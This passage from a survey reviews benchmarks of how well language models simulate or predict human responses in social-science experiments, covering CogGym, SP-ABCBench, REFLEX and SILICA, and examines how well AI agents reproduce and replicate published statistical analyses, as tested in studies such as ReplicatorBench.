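*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is the newest large comparison. It covers 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, and 258 experiments from 100 papers on commonsense reasoning, such as judging how much blame someone deserves or what a speaker meant. Each model answered every question ten times.

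The main score is R², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers within an experiment. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.59 on experiments in text. Larger models did better within nearly every family:

| Family | R² on text experiments, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 0.46, Sonnet 4.5: 0.52, Opus 4.7: 0.55 |
| Gemini | 3 Flash: 0.52, 3.1 Pro: 0.59 |
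| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini: 0.47, GPT-5.2: 0.51 |
| GPT OSS | 20b: 0.46, 120b: 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Flash: 0.45, Pro: 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.35, 70B: 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B: 0.12, 4B: 0.30, 9B: 0.35, 35B: 0.49 |

Newer models were not clearly better after controlling for size. Among open models, Wu and colleagues found that a later release date added almost nothing on text experiments (0.01 per year, p = .64). GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.52, slightly higher than GPT-5.2.

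Wu and colleagues also measured an approximate human ceiling for model scores, which HumanStudy-Bench lacks. They repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, scored only 0.62 on the same experiments.

However, R² is a squared correlation, so it ignores scale and would give a perfect score of 1 to a model whose predictions were exactly reversed. It also doesn't reward models for varying their answers as much as people do. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variability of people's answers, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

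The order of the top models also depends on which experiments are included. When Wu and colleagues kept only the experiments with enough individual human data to estimate reliability, Grok 4.3's score on text rose from 0.52 to 0.60, which put it in first place.

### When smaller models win

On the security and privacy benchmark SP-ABCBench, by contrast, larger models did not consistently score higher. In February 2026, Li and colleagues reported that 12 models from 2025 had average scores between 50.4 and 63.6 out of 100. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0, while the full GPT-4.1 scored 50.4, the lowest of the 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored highest, 5 points above the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The GPT-5 models averaged less than 3 points above the GPT-4.1 models, and giving GPT-5 more reasoning lowered its score by 1 point.

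Li and colleagues ran no significance tests, arguing that more runs would make any difference significant. More runs do reduce the error from randomness in the answers, but not the error from the choice of tests. Scores varied between tests with a standard deviation of 27 points, so an average over 30 tests has a standard error of about 5. Some of this error cancels when models are compared on the same tests, but gaps of 1 to 3 points are still very weak evidence of a real difference.

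The scoring of the 11 behaviour tests is a bigger problem. It uses the ratio between two rates, such as the share of people who disclose something on a casual website divided by the share on a formal one. A ratio of 1 means no effect and scores 50. Above that, the score is 50 + 50 × ln(ratio)/ln(100), so it keeps rising until the ratio reaches 100, whatever the human ratio is.

Suppose 70% of people disclose on the casual site and 50% on the formal one. A model that reproduces these rates exactly has a ratio of 1.4 and scores 54. A model that discloses equally often on both sites scores 50, and one that exaggerates the effect, disclosing 90% of the time on the casual site and 9% on the formal one, scores 75. A low score on these tests therefore can't show that a model is less like people.

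The smaller model's advantage also depends on the agent design. GPT-4.1 Mini's 10-point lead came from agents given only demographic details. Li and colleagues also tried personas written for each test, which describe, for example, how readily someone accepts an app's permissions. These personas raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's by 6.6, putting the larger model ahead by about 3 points.

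Test-specific personas lowered the average score on attitude questionnaires to 54.5, from 71.9 with personas that described only a general attitude to privacy, because they made the simulated people too uniform. For example, 754 of 759 agents chose the top of the scale when asked whether they shred personal documents. On behaviour tests, the test-specific personas scored highest, but only by about 2 points.

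### Why the results disagree

| Benchmark | Scores from | What earns a high score | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanStudy-Bench | 2026 | Clear evidence for the effects people show | No clear pattern |
| SimBench | 2025 | Stating what share of people choose each answer | Better |
| Ziems and colleagues | July 2026 | Giving high probability to people's actual answers | Mostly better |
| SP-ABCBench | February 2026 | Matching questionnaire results, and large effects in the right direction | Often worse |
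| CogGym | September 2026 | Average answers that rise and fall with people's | Better |

Part of the disagreement comes from which models each benchmark includes. CogGym's text scores run from 0.08 to 0.59, but many of the lowest belong to models with under 5 billion parameters, which HumanStudy-Bench doesn't test. The six models in both benchmarks have CogGym scores between 0.40 and 0.52. Twelve studies could easily be too few to detect a real trend across such a narrow range.

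The two benchmarks agree fairly well on how those six models rank. Gemini 3 Flash comes first and DeepSeek V3.2 last in both, and the rank correlation between average PAS and CogGym's text score is about 0.9. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the benchmarks' results seem to conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

The tasks also differ. SimBench asks chat models to estimate what people would say, which depends largely on knowledge. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with competition mathematics. HumanStudy-Bench requires the model to give the answers itself. A model can get better at estimating people's answers without getting better at answering as they would, and Wu and colleagues found a large gap between the two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's median error on text experiments was 0.11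 when it stated the distribution of human answers, and 0.29 when they built the distribution from ten of its own answers.

Larger models may also be worse at reproducing findings in which people make mistakes. Several of the classic studies in HumanStudy-Bench test whether people fall for a bias, and a model that reasons well will sometimes avoid it. Li and colleagues suspect something similar in their privacy tests, where people rely on rough rules of thumb. CogGym was not built to detect this. Wu and colleagues chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, and only 11 of the 258 report accuracy. On those 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate than people (73% versus 79%). Ziems and colleagues' results fit this idea better, since scale helped little on tasks that depend on risk aversion and other human habits.

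The benchmarks also define success differently. In CogGym, a model gets credit for correctly rating one story as more blameworthy than another, and such differences are often large and obvious. HumanStudy-Bench tests whether a specific change, such as describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, shifts the answers. CogGym's trend is therefore weaker evidence for choosing a model to test small changes in wording.

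The newest model in these five comparisons came out in April, so none is recent by the standards of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is newer, but the audit described in the previous section tested it on only two climate experiments.

### Training models on past experiments

All 40 agents in HumanStudy-Bench use models as their developers released them. Another approach is to finetune a model on real participants' answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this, SocSci210, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The experiments all come from a US programme that runs social scientists' studies on nationally representative samples.

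During training, the model reads a person's demographic details, the version of the experiment they saw and the question, and learns to predict that person's answer. Kolluri and colleagues call the resulting models Socrates. They measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers on experiments not used in training. In the September 2025 preprint, the distance for the larger Socrates model, which has 14 billion parameters, was 26% smaller than for the same model before this training and 13% smaller than GPT-4o's. In the November 2025 conference version, the figures are 36% and 15%.

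The gains were much larger when the model was trained on some conditions of the same experiment, which improved its predictions for the others by 71%. That could help a researcher who has tested three versions of a message and wants to estimate the effect of a fourth, but it requires human data from that experiment first.

The percentage improvements are hard to interpret without the underlying distances. Kolluri and colleagues give about 0.2 as the distance for a uniform guess and 0.1 for resampled human data, which they treat as the best achievable. If those figures apply, a model that starts out as accurate as a uniform guess can improve by at most 50%. A 71% improvement would then mean the model started out worse than a uniform guess.

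Results for another finetuned model suggest that such training carries over only partly to new kinds of experiments. Centaur is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, finetuned on the choices of about 60,000 people in Psych-101. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than the untuned Llama but well below the ordinary chat version, which scored 16.6. On CogGym's text experiments, Centaur scored 0.42 and the chat version scored 0.48. Training on laboratory choices apparently helped less with surveys and moral judgments than general training did.

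Kolluri and colleagues also scored distributions rather than effects. They argue that this is enough because every statistical test depends on the distribution of answers in each condition. A perfect match would be enough, but a close one can still get the difference between conditions wrong, as with SimBench. HumanStudy-Bench scores that difference, so testing Socrates on it would show whether finetuning helps a model's answers lead to the same conclusions as people's.

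## Recalling, predicting and simulating a result

A model whose answers match a published finding may have recalled the result from its training data, predicted it from the design, or responded to the experiment as people do. A single score can't usually show which of these happened, but each ability has its own signs:

- Recall fails if the result came out after training ended. If someone changes the experiment so that people would answer differently, recall still gives the old result.
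- Prediction can work for unpublished results and altered experiments.
- In a simulation, the model sees only one condition at a time. Nobody tells it what the comparison is, and the effect has to appear when researchers compare the answers from separate sessions.

Testing a model on unpublished results rules out recall of those results but doesn't separate prediction from simulation. Separating them requires collecting both predictions and simulated responses from the same model on the same experiments. Recall can also affect simulation, since a model may recognise a famous study halfway through simulating a participant and answer accordingly.

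### Seventy survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had recorded their plans in advance.

GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical respondent, the material from one condition and a survey question, and estimated how that person would answer. The researchers compared the simulated answers between conditions. For example, if simulated support for a policy averaged 58 out of 100 with a message and 50 without it, the predicted effect would be 8 points.

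This method is somewhere between prediction and simulation. The effect comes from comparing separate answers, as in a simulation, but each answer is an estimate of what someone else would say. The method can predict an average effect well even if the estimates vary much less than real people's answers.

GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for predictions from prominent open models, and for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training. Recall can't explain GPT-4's success on those studies, although its training data may well have included reports of similar experiments.

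The published claims are slightly more modest than those in an earlier working paper. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects and said that GPT-4 equalled or surpassed human forecasters.

GPT-4 was much worse at estimating the size of the effects. In an article about the study, the economist Bickley puts GPT-4's predictions at around twice the real effects. A study planned around these predictions would therefore be far too small. The exaggeration is also why, in Shao and colleagues' reanalysis of these experiments, GPT-4 did so poorly against a simulation that always reports zero.

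Ashokkumar and colleagues also used 15 megastudies, large projects that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, so their errors must partly differ. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though some differences favoured white and Republican samples.

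### Forecasts by newer models

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models, up to GPT-6 Astra, on economics papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models had no web access. They read the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and forecast each effect directly, without simulating participants.

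The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers first released in 2026. For Astra, only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May were recent enough. Its median error on those was 0.053 standard deviations. Many of the effects were tiny, so even using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of only 0.082.

Squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily, show a clearer advantage:

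| Forecast, papers since May 2026 | Mean squared error | After removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The last column covers only the questions with a known standard error. It subtracts the error due to chance in the human results, which no forecast could avoid. By that measure, Astra's error is 62% lower than the error from always forecasting zero.

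The newer models also seem to have largely stopped exaggerating effect sizes. When Vivalt fitted a line to the reported and forecast effects, the slopes were 0.86 for Astra, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8. A slope of 0.86 means that when the forecast rises by 0.10 standard deviations, the real effect rises by about 0.086 on average. If predictions were twice as large as the real effects, the slope would be about 0.5. But better models can't account for all of the improvement, because GPT-4 was estimating the answers of individual respondents to survey experiments, while these models forecast effects directly and on different studies.

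To guard against results leaking into the training data, Vivalt excluded papers with earlier public findings and asked the models to flag any results they recalled. The models flagged some of the excluded papers but none of those kept. The published averages allow another check. Only four of the 36 papers came out in January, just after the reported end of GPT-5.5's training data in December, and their effects were very large. Always forecasting zero would have given a mean squared error of about 0.34 on those four, compared with about 0.03 for GPT-5.5. The large effects were probably easy to foresee rather than leaked, since the older GPT-5.1 also had a low error of about 0.04.

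Selection is a bigger limitation. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions generated from the registered plans reached the main sample, mostly because the papers had no clearly matching result. The forecasts may be less accurate for planned outcomes that researchers did not report.

Two older projects also tested direct prediction. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which study people in everyday settings. According to *The AI interviewer*, the system was about 78% accurate. How good that is depends on how often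 the experiments worked as their designers hoped.

Language models can also predict results outside social science. BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark, contains pairs of study abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and the task is to pick the real one. Language models were right 81% of the time and human neuroscientists 63%, as Neuroscience News reported in *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. BrainGPT, a model specialised in neuroscience, reached 86%. Guessing would score 50%, so on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the general models scored 62% and the neuroscientists 26%.

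In a press release quoted by Lennon (2024), the lead author, Ken Luo, contrasted the ability to predict results with the "backward-looking ability to retrieve past information". But the test may still measure retrieval, since a model that had read the real abstract could recognise it. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than forecasting a result from a study plan.

### Right about the effect, wrong in the simulation

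None of these tests shows whether a model that predicts an effect would also show that effect when acting as a participant. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same material. Its benchmark, REFLEX, has 30 experiments based on classic studies of how people behave in groups, markets and networks.

In the judgment task, the model reads about a scenario and one change to it, such as a new penalty, and states which way the outcome will move. In the simulation task, simulated participants act out the scenario with and without the change, usually over several rounds. They make offers, vote or contribute money, and the outcome depends only on these actions.

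The net directional score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing between the two directions would average 0. The best of eight models, GLM-5.3, judged the direction correctly in 27.6 of the 30 experiments on average and wrongly in 2.2, which gives a score of 0.847. When it simulated the experiments, it got 19.8 right and 6.2 wrong, for a score of 0.453. In the other 4, the change made no difference. The other seven models also scored higher when judging than when simulating.

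Zheng and colleagues give a short proof that matching people's beliefs isn't enough to match their behaviour. Suppose that a change raises the probability of believing that cooperation pays from 1/4 to 3/4, for people and for a model alike:

- People cooperate only when they believe it pays, so the effect on cooperation is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.
- The model always cooperates, so the effect is 1 − 1 = 0.

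A second proof shows that matching each person's actions isn't enough. Two players each pick 0 or 1 at random. In the next round, the first player repeats their choice. If the second player can't see that choice, they repeat their own, and the two match half the time. If the second player can see it, people copy it and always match, while the model's simulated player picks the other number and never matches. Every player picks 1 half the time in every round, so individual actions look identical between people and the simulation. But showing the choice raises the rate of matching by 1/2 among people and lowers it by 1/2 in the simulation.

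The proofs show that these failures are possible, not that they are common. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) provides some evidence of a similar problem in practice. In that study, choosing prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of individual untreated people made the estimated treatment effects less accurate.

The gap between judging and simulating also varies a lot by subject. These are averages over the eight models in REFLEX:

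| Subject | Experiments | Judging | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural economics | 7 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Politics and public governance | 4 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Social psychology and groups | 6 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Networks and communication | 7 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Markets, reputation and labour | 3 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Culture and norms | 3 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

There is almost no gap in social psychology, and in networks and communication the simulations are no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues think errors build up as participants react to one another, and found that simulations did worse when more steps separated the change from the outcome. This fits the table, but with only 30 experiments it is hard to separate the effect of the number of steps from other differences between fields.

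When the researchers included GLM-5.3's own judgment in the prompt, its simulation score rose from 0.453 to 0.520. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the hint could have had no effect or closed more than half of the gap between judging and simulating. Rewording the role instructions changed the score more, from 0.220 with the worst of five paraphrases to 0.593 with the best. That range is almost as wide as the gap, so a single simulation score is weak evidence of how well a model could do with other instructions.

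### Can memory only help?

Liu and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold even though the experiments in HumanStudy-Bench are famous, because memorisation would raise scores and the scores are still low. If they are right, the true gap between models and people is at least as large as the one they report.

In the first of two checks, they rewrote the materials of two studies, either paraphrasing them or replacing the names of people, places and institutions with generic descriptions. They then ran four models on each version three times.

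| Study | Original PAS | Paraphrased | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe's side-effect stories | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The scores hardly changed, so the models don't depend on the exact wording. But someone who knows the trust game would still recognise it, because the rewritten versions keep the same rules, amounts and answer options. Anonymising is an especially weak test for the chairman story, which has hardly any names to remove.

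The second check was to ask two models whether they recognised each study and could name its authors or the type of experiment:

| Model | Knobe: recognised | Knobe: PAS | Trust game: recognised | Trust game: PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing it. The trust game shows that it isn't sufficient, but the evidence that it isn't necessary is weaker, because a model that fails to name Knobe's study may still have learned the pattern from discussions of the story. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cover only part of the suite and can't rule out every effect of earlier exposure.

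Exposure to published experiments can also make a model worse at reproducing their results, because textbooks describe both how people answered and how they should have answered. A model that recognises the framing problem may recall that people switch between the sure and the risky option, but it may also recall that the two versions are equivalent and give the same answer to both.

Suppose 70% of people choose the sure option when the outcomes are described as gains and 30% when they are described as losses. A simulation has 50 participants in each condition. Those who don't recognise the problem answer as people do. The table gives the approximate PAS if those who do recognise it either copy the human pattern or choose the sure option both times, assuming overwhelming human evidence:

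| Share who recognise the problem | They copy the human pattern | They choose the sure option both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three quarters | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.09 |

So if a model recognizes a study, that can ruin a simulation that would otherwise be nearly perfect. The low score would then be due to the study's fame, and the same model might do much better on an obscure study.

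Some results hint that this happens. Simulated participants in HumanStudy-Bench often choose the sure option in both versions of the framing problem, though general caution would produce the same choices. In the trust game, the model with the higher recognition rate scored lower, but this compares only two models. Liu and colleagues point out that the best-known strategic games had the worst scores, and treat this as evidence against memorisation. It is evidence against the idea that memory inflates the scores, but the same result would be expected if recognising a game lowers them.

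Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly in REFLEX by giving GLM-5.3 historical material about the classic studies before the simulation. Its score fell from 0.453 to 0.413, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.18 to 0.11, so the result doesn't show whether reminders help or hurt. On current evidence, memory could raise or lower HumanStudy-Bench scores, so it isn't safe to treat the reported gap as a minimum.

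### Making the remembered answer wrong

A stronger design changes the experiment so that the famous result no longer makes sense. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this in a benchmark called SILICA, using 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. SILICA includes versions with a new cover story, different numbers, or payoffs that reward different behaviour. The rewritten materials in HumanStudy-Bench change at most the cover story.

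The clearest example is the ultimatum game, played with 100 points. People tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the altered game, the responder gets 40 points for refusing instead of nothing, so refusing any offer below 40 earns more than accepting it. Offers between about 33 and 40 therefore distinguish a model that sticks to the remembered human threshold, which will accept 37, from one that follows the new payoffs, which will refuse it.

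At first, the models played both roles, and seven of nine never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. The results for the 12 models were:

| What happened when refusing paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Refused up to 37 and accepted from 40 | 1 |
| Threshold rose, classed as part of the way | 2 |
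| Threshold fell | 2 |
| Threshold didn't change | 3 |
| Threshold appeared at 30, near the human one | 1 |
| No clear threshold | 3 |

Qwen3-32B provides the strongest evidence of memory. It had no threshold in the normal game, but in the altered one it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which left it with 7 and 3 points fewer than refusing would have. R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason before answering, was also the only one that clearly followed the payoffs. Neither memory nor payoffs explain how most of the other models behaved. Qwen3-8B, for instance, accepted every offer in both games, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

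Two of the classifications are debatable. Qwen2.5-7B, in the second row, raised its threshold from 33 to 40. If it also refused 40, it lost nothing by refusing, since refusing also earned it 40, and it arguably followed the payoffs. Mistral, one of the models whose threshold fell, went from 50 to 45, which was closer to the best response.

The altered game also has no human results to compare with. People might refuse 45 points out of 100 because the split seems unfair, even if refusing leaves them with only 40. A model that follows the payoffs isn't just repeating the old result, but it may still not behave like a person. Testing simulation would require running the altered game with people too.

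Following behaviour over time is another test that needs no altered payoffs. In the public goods game, four players decide each round how much of 20 points to put into a shared pool. People start at around half and give less in later rounds. Of the 11 models with enough data, eight gave close to the human average in the first round, but none matched it in the final round, and seven gave more at the end than at the start. Matching the first round is weak evidence, because a model could recall that people give half or just pick the middle of the range. Contributions from a simple formula that cooperates as long as others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

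These games also suggest that textbook answers aren't the main reason simulations fail. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas a purely selfish player who looked ahead would never cooperate. Only two of the 12 models cooperated less than people do. The other ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and five of them almost always cooperated, like the imaginary model in the first REFLEX proof.

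### Choosing between two lives

Testing the model before the human results are public also rules out recall. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave people pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. The analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before anyone had published the results.

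The values that GPT-5.4's choices implied for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of the human values. The researchers estimate that it picked the life most people would prefer in 86% to 92% of pairs. GPT-5.4 may have been trained on other research about what people would pay for a longer life, but it can't have copied the answers to this survey.

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is easier to explain as prediction than as better-than-human simulation. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life. Two random people will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and so will a random person and a perfectly simulated participant. A model that always picks the first life will agree with a random person 70% of the time.

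Abdel Haq and colleagues recognise that lower noise could explain part of the result, and they do not claim that the model reproduces the spread of human answers. They aim to estimate typical preferences, for which a consistent model is useful. A model that simulated the survey would pick the second life 30% of the time and would get a worse score on this comparison.

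## Recomputing published results from data

In another kind of test, the model receives a published claim and the data behind it, whereas in the tests described so far it starts without any answers from the experiment's participants. With the data, the model has to write and run statistical code to reproduce the result. In a harder version, it gets data from new participants and has to decide whether the claim still holds.

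### Reproducible, robust, replicable

Researchers distinguish three properties of a published result, and Knobe's chairman story can illustrate all of them:

- A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives it again. Here that means taking Knobe's 78 answers, running the same chi-squared test and getting 27.2.
- It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data lead to the same conclusion. For example, Yates's correction, a common adjustment for small samples, lowers the chi-squared to 24.9, which is still overwhelming evidence of a difference.
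- It is replicable if new data support it. The German survey asked 2,295 new people about the chairman and found an even larger gap.

Reproducibility may sound like a formality, but published results often fail even this test. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the authors of only 146. They counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of the published one and p-values were within .05. Success depended heavily on what the reanalysts had to work with:

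| Available material | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Only the sources for rebuilding the dataset | 11.0% | 38.1% |
| All papers tested | 52.6% | 72.1% |

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d, and 57% came within 0.20. 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 2% reached the opposite conclusion, and the rest found no effect or were inconclusive.

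A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. Converting Knobe's chi-squared to a correlation and then to d gives 1.46 without Yates's correction and 1.37 with it. A widely used Python function applies the correction by default, so an analyst's result could fall outside the tolerance just because they kept the default setting.

### Claude reanalyses 180 studies

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (June 2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues asked language models to recompute published results from data. They used 180 studies from SCORE, a US government-funded programme that extracts claims from social science papers and has researchers test them.

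For each study, annotators wrote the main claim as a short sentence without statistical details. Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim, the paper and a dataset, but not the original code. It had to choose the sample, variables and statistical model, run one analysis and report the test statistic from its own code. The prompt prohibited copying numbers from the paper. Holtdirk and colleagues converted the statistic to d, averaged it over five separate runs, and took a majority vote on the conclusion.

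Opus produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. The table gives results for the other 169 and for the subset of 82 that human analysts had also reanalysed in the robustness project.

| Agreement with the original | Opus, all 169 | Opus, 82 studies | People, same 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| d within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |

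These figures imply that Opus did much worse on the remaining 87 studies, with about 9% within 0.05 and 36% within 0.20. The main reason is probably that Opus got data from a later replication when the original data were unavailable, which was rare among the 82 studies. A correct analysis of replication data shouldn't be expected to give the original effect size. Even if the true effect were unchanged, a new study of Knobe's size would give a d within 0.05 of the original only about 11% of the time, and within 0.20 about 41% of the time. The headline figure of 24% therefore mixes reproducibility with replicability.

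Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the comparison with people isn't fair either, because the human analysts could choose whatever analysis they thought best, while Opus was prompted to follow the paper's methods section. Opus's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but at only 0.11 with the human analysts' averages.

The methods section made almost no difference. Opus came within 0.05 in 24% of studies without it and in 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the dataset mostly determine which analysis the model picks. Memory of the published numbers is a less likely explanation, because when they asked Opus about the papers without giving it the data, its responses indicated familiarity with 14 of the 180. None of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the truth.

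GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 came closer than Opus to the original effect sizes, with results within 0.05 in 34% and 31% of studies. They reached the original conclusion in 81% and 83% of studies, almost the same as Opus. But agreement on the conclusion is a weak test here, because a model that always endorsed the original claim would score 100%.

### Whose mistake is it?

When a recomputed number differs from the published one, the model may have made an error. Some errors are easy to catch. In nine of Holtdirk and colleagues' runs, the agent mislabeled one kind of test statistic as another, which produced a d of about 40,000.

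Often, though, the paper leaves out something the analyst needs. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, without the original code or results. Human checkers had already confirmed that all 48 were reproducible. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, got the sign of 91% of the coefficients right, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". One paper didn't explain which number in the dataset stood for Democrats, so the agents had to guess. The GPT-5.4 agent correctly guessed 200, while an agent using Claude guessed 100.

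Kohler and colleagues used a language model to label the source of each discrepancy, and it labeled the paper as the source more often than the agent. This result is shaky because human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 labels they checked and were unsure about 10 others.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, give a more detailed breakdown for 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. (This team is separate from the one behind HumanStudy-Bench.) Their agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 individual claims, with numbers counting as reproduced if they were within 5%. Another 3.5% were close. They sorted the 420 failures by cause:

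| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 59.8% |
| Agent's error | 11.4% |
| Paper doesn't fully specify the analysis | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 6.7% |
| Suspected grading error | 4.8% |
| Unknown | 6.2% |

Data problems dominate partly because the registry has changed. For example, its main releases have left out Detroit since 2022, so a correct analysis can give different answers on the old and current data.

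Analysts can get different results from the same data without anyone making a mistake. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents independently analyse ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. When asked how trading volume had changed, some agents measured it in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents using the same measure the span was at most 0.25 points. If the original researchers had used shares, every agent that had reasonably used dollars would fail under a score based on closeness to the published number.

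Models can also search for such choices deliberately, but their warnings need checking. In the cancer study, an agent varied the analyses behind 579 findings that it had fully reproduced, and flagged 55 whose conclusions seemed to change substantially. Experts reviewed ten of the flags and found that nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative analysis. They left the tenth unresolved.

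### ReplicatorBench

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry out a replication. The benchmark comes from the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, and three universities. It contains 39 studies from SCORE that human teams had already tried to replicate. A replication counted as successful if the new effect was significant at the .05 level and followed the original pattern. By the paper's count, 20 succeeded and 19 failed.

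The agent works through three stages:

1. Extraction: it reads the paper, records 24 pieces of information about the claim and the study, and searches the web for new data.
2. Generation: it writes a plan for the replication in advance, then prepares the code and runs the analysis.
3. Interpretation: it compares the output with the original result and decides whether the replication succeeded.

An agent that finds no data can still continue, because the benchmark supplies the human team's new data for the later stages. In the main tests it also supplies the code.

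| Model | Information extracted | Found at least one data source | Plan | Execution | Interpretation | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.7 | 63% | 79.4 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 61.0 | 58% | 83.8 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 58% | 77.5 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9 | 58% | 69.2 | 69.1 | 87.0 | 19 of 39 |

The columns without percentages or counts are scores out of 100. Human annotators scored 71.3 on extraction. Web search was the weakest part, and no model found all the required sources for more than 16% of the studies that involved a search. All four models are old as of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

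The verdict column is the most reliable, because GPT-4o graded the extraction, plans, execution and interpretation. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge instead, o3's interpretation score fell from 94.5 to 72.1. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.40.

Code that runs without errors can still lead to the wrong verdict. In one case, an agent translating a program into Python left out the step that loads the data, and the Python version crashed. The agent fixed the crash by loading a file called "data_clean", but the original program used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the Python version then ran without errors on the wrong data.

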